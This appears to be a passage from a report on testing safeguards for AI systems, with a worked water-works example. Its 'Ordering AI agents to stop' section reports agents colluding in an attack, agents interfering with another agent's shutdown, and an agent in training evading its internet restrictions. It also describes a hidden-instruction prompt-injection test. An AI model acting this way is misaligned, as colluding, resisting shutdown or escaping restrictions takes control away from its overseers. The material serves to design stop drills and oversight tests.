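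### False threats in airport X-ray images

Airports have inserted errors into real work for decades, in a practice called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener raises the alarm or misses the threat, an on-screen message identifies it as artificial. The airport can then calculate a catch rate without putting a weapon through the machine.

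The insertions matter because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who also found fewer threats when threats were rare. The screeners' performance improved after a block of images in which half contained a threat and they learned the right answer each time. Inserted errors may therefore improve detection as well as measure it.

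The measured catch rate therefore applies only while the insertions continue. If the water works used its AI system as an adviser and inserted one false dose a week among 672 suggestions, operators would see a dangerous suggestion about 16 times as often as before. If the managers later stopped the insertions to save time, the operators would probably catch real errors at a lower rate than the one recorded.

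Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied whether airports can use these data to judge individual screeners. They recommended pooling results for long enough to get a large sample, and using a large, representative library of threat images. They also advised accounting for each image's difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to find than a pistol seen from the side.

A good score at the screen may also be a poor measure of the rest of the checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried fake weapons and explosives past airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, an officer patted down an investigator and missed the fake explosive taped to his back, a failure that a test with artificial images can't detect. Likewise, swapping a sample at the water works tests the operator and the meter,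 but not whether the outlet valve closes.

### Ordering AI agents to stop

Stop orders for AI agents should have a separate drill, because work an agent has started elsewhere may continue after the agent stops. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. Under the 2026 proposal, agents would get no system access until they passed. An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. A reply from the model that it will stop provides little protection if the harness still lets it use them.

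Because of the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face, the proposal also calls for drills with agents working as a team. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a later experiment with 17 AI models, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The setting was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in real workplaces, but it is still a good reason not to approve a team of agents just because each agent passed alone.

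The rule against access before passing creates a practical problem, because an agent with no access has nothing to stop doing. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, offers a way around this for broadband companies:

1. Give a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including a message waiting to go to a supplier and an account update in a queue.
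2. Withdraw its permission halfway through.
3. Check independently that the queued actions stopped, that its credentials no longer work, and that any tasks it had delegated also ended.
4. Confirm that the logs recorded all of this.

Tsipursky adds a second test, in which the agent must summarise a document containing a hidden instruction, such as a supposed new policy to forward records to a strange address. The agent passes if it ignores the instruction.

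The independent check in the third step is essential. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a military logistics system and sees confirmation on the screen, while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The receiving equipment's records would reveal the continued redirection. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and keeping other records where the agent can't access them. At the water works, the operator should look at the pump motor after a stop, because the AI system can write the dose record.

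Some of an agent's actions can continue after it has been successfully stopped. For example, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. The drill should therefore include one action that has just left the agent's control, so that staff practise finding and reversing it.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows why time to notice and time to stop should be measured separately. An agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff were confused about whether to stop the run. They ended it by hand about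 two and a half hours later.

OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, which blocks a job's access to its AI models within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. One strength is that the block works even if the job's own software doesn't obey. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the instruction, so the system wouldn't shorten two hours of confusion beforehand. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop.

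Confusion over authority may be common. Financial Express also describes a paper by Oren Perez that analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable way to stop the system in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal, not technical. A drill in which an engineer stops the agent on a manager's signal would not reveal confusion over authority, so the person who would be on duty should have to decide alone whether to stop the agent.

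In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend drills and outside auditors, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also want operators to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) Companies that only use agents could sensibly run the same checks after each major update.

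One successful drill is weak evidence that a safeguard works, though. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. An agent that stops in one drill might leave a task running in the next. Participants in the same NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If a drill confirms that people can't react in time on a particular job, more practice won't help much, and the stop has to be automatic.

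### How many trials are enough

Suppose the operators catch all 30 errors that a supervisor inserts. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero. If they miss a share *p* of errors, and each trial is independent, the chance of 30 catches in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

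*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Thirty trials without a miss are therefore still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit. With one miss in 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

| To show a miss rate below | Trials needed without a miss | Time at one trial a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 months |
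| 5% | 59 | 14 months |
| 1% | 299 | Nearly 6 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 58 years |

A small plant can therefore show that its staff catch 90% of errors, but it can hardly show that they catch 99.9%. A claim of 99.9% for any human check is probably a guess.

The average can also hide a weak operator. If eight of the works' nine trained people catch every error and the ninth catches none, the average miss rate is 11%, but it is 100% when the ninth person is alone on a night shift. The supervisor should therefore spread the trials over people, shifts and kinds of error. Full fallback drills are too rare for such statistics, since 30 of them would take 15 years at two a year. The managers should use them to measure times and find broken equipment.

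### When a human response counts as a tenfold reduction

Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA), a method from the chemical industry, gives a standard way to credit a human safeguard. The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed:

Frequency of harm = frequency of the failure × P(first safeguard fails) × P(second safeguard fails) × …

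The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) typically gives a human response a failure probability of 0.1, which is a tenfold reduction in risk. To earn this credit, the response has to meet several conditions:

- A clear and reliable signal tells the person to act.
- The person has enough time. The book's examples allow 10 or 40 minutes.
- The action is simple, and the person has written instructions and training for it.
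- The signal and the response don't depend on whatever caused the failure, or on another safeguard that the analyst has already counted.
- The organisation can audit the response, for example through test records.

A response that fails one of these conditions normally gets no credit. An operator who approves doses by looking at the AI system's own screen fails the independence condition. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) treats AI as a dependent source of failure, for which the usual assumption of independence doesn't hold. This supports the stricter reading of LOPA for any check that uses the AI system's data.

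Hourly testing with the separate meter could meet the conditions. If the whole routine counts as one safeguard, the 3.5 dangerous changes a year become:

3.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 a year, or about once in 3 years

An outlet valve that closes automatically when its own sensor finds too much or too little chlorine could reduce this further. If the valve fails one time in 100:

3.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0035 a year, or about once in 290 years

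The automatic valve provides ten times as much protection as the people do. LOPA's figure for people is deliberately cautious, and the managers may want to replace it with a more favourable one, since people usually have three or four hourly tests in which to catch a dangerous dose before it is too late. Whether the managers can count each test separately depends on how people make mistakes.

### Human reliability analysis

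Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person fails at a task. The analyst breaks the task into steps, assigns each step a basic error rate, and adjusts that rate for conditions such as stress, time and training. The best-known source of these rates is a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983.

The Commission's later SPAR-H method (2005) is simpler. It starts with an error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, and multiplies each by factors for eight conditions. Missing or misleading instruments, for example, multiply the diagnosis rate by 50:

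0.01 × 50 = 0.5

An operator who relies on a false dose record would therefore miss the problem about half the time. The calculation helps show which condition to fix first, but the 0.5 is not a measurement. The older data come largely from nuclear plants and similar work with conventional instruments, and experts estimated many of the values. Unlike a broken gauge, a language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. A gauge also fails in much the same way each time, while an AI system's errors can change with the next update.

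Valiaveedu wants the data behind an AI system to include rare events and engineers to evaluate the model under operating conditions. It would be sensible to test the people around the system the same way. A plant could use a handbook's rates to plan its first tests, then replace those rates with its own as it collects results from deliberately inserted errors.

### Missed tests at the water works

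The managers now estimate how often bad water would get past the hourly tests. They first have to change a setting on the separate meter, which stores the highest and lowest chlorine levels only since the last test. With that setting, only one test can reveal a wrong dose that lasts 15 minutes, and at a 10% miss rate, bad water would reach the town about once in 3 years. If the meter keeps its record for four hours instead, later tests in that period can also reveal the wrong dose.

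Staff have to detect a wrong dose within 3.5 hours. A dose that goes wrong in the first half hour after a test faces three more tests in that time, and one that goes wrong in the second half hour faces four. Suppose each test misses 10% of wrong doses, independently of the others:

1. All three tests miss: 0.1³ = 0.001
2. All four tests miss: 0.1⁴ = 0.0001
3. Half the wrong doses fall in each group, so the average is (0.001 + 0.0001) ÷ 2 = 0.00055
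4. Bad water reaches the town 3.5 × 0.00055 = 0.001925 times a year
5. 1 ÷ 0.001925 ≈ once in 520 years

But all the tests use the same meter. A common cause is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, and a meter that always shows a normal reading would defeat every test. Suppose the meter is faulty in this way 1% of the time, or between three and four days a year:

1. The meter is faulty and every test misses: 0.01
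2. The meter works but every test still misses: 0.99 × 0.00055 = 0.00054
3. The total is 0.01 + 0.00054 = 0.01054
4. Bad water reaches the town 3.5 × 0.01054 = 0.0369 times a year
5. 1 ÷ 0.0369 ≈ once in 27 years

Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such event rises from about 9% to about 84%. More careful operators would barely help. If each test missed only 1% of wrong doses, the average time between events would rise from 27 years to about 29. Checking the meter each morning against a sample of known strength would help much more. If that cut the share of time the meter is faulty to 0.1%, bad water would reach the town about once in 180 years.

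People can be a common cause too. The same operator may do all the tests on a shift, and someone who misreads the meter at two o'clock may misread it again at three. Swain and Guttmann's handbook offers formulas for the chance of a second error after a first, depending on how closely the tasks are linked. With a working meter and a basic miss rate of 10%, they give:

| Link between tests | Chance of a miss after a miss | Bad water reaches the town about once in |
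|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 520 years |
| Low | 14.5% | 240 years |
| Moderate | 23% | 90 years |
| High | 55% | 12 years |
| Complete | 100% | 3 years |

Nobody at the works knows which row applies. The last row gives the same result as LOPA's single tenfold credit, so that credit seems reasonable until the managers have evidence for something better. They could gather that evidence by having two operators alternate and by checking whether a person who misses one inserted error tends to miss the next.

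These estimates also assume that faults occur at random, but an intruder who knew the meter was broken could choose that week to alter the dose.

### Evidence to demand before deployment

A reviewer, such as a regulator or board member, should ask for test records, not just a description of the safeguards. Each item below includes a result that should block the proposed placement.

| Evidence | Result that should block the placement |
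|---|---|
| Inserted errors and correct cases, listed by person and type, with the number of trials | The highest miss rate consistent with the trials is above the rate the safety case assumes |
| Times to notice and to stop, from unannounced drills that include a night shift | The slowest total exceeds the time to harm |
| Records from the receiving equipment after a stop order, with all agents running together | Any unauthorised action continues after the deadline |
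| A fallback run by an ordinary shift | Essential service runs out before the crew restores it |
| A list of every meter, network, password, supplier and person that the safeguards share | One fault on the list defeats them all |
| The cost of the safeguards, and the error rate of the work without AI | The system costs more than it saves, or does more harm than the process it replaces |

Someone other than the supplier should run at least some of the tests. There is little settled guidance on how to do this after deployment, and NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods, including field studies. The reviewer should also ask when the last test took place and whether the supplier has changed the model since.

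The organisation can often respond to a bad test result by giving the AI system less to do. If people notice errors reliably but too late, the organisation could limit the system to giving advice, or let it act under a tighter cap. If stopping the system leaves tasks running, the organisation could remove its permission to delegate. The water works' system should not control the pump speed at all, since no staff test could show that people would react to a surge in time.

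An organization should not deploy the system if no useful placement passes the tests. The water works should use its chlorine adviser only if operators catch more than one in five of its dangerous suggestions. If they caught just 2 of 30 inserted as a test, the managers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in five, and should leave the dose to the fixed-rule controller.
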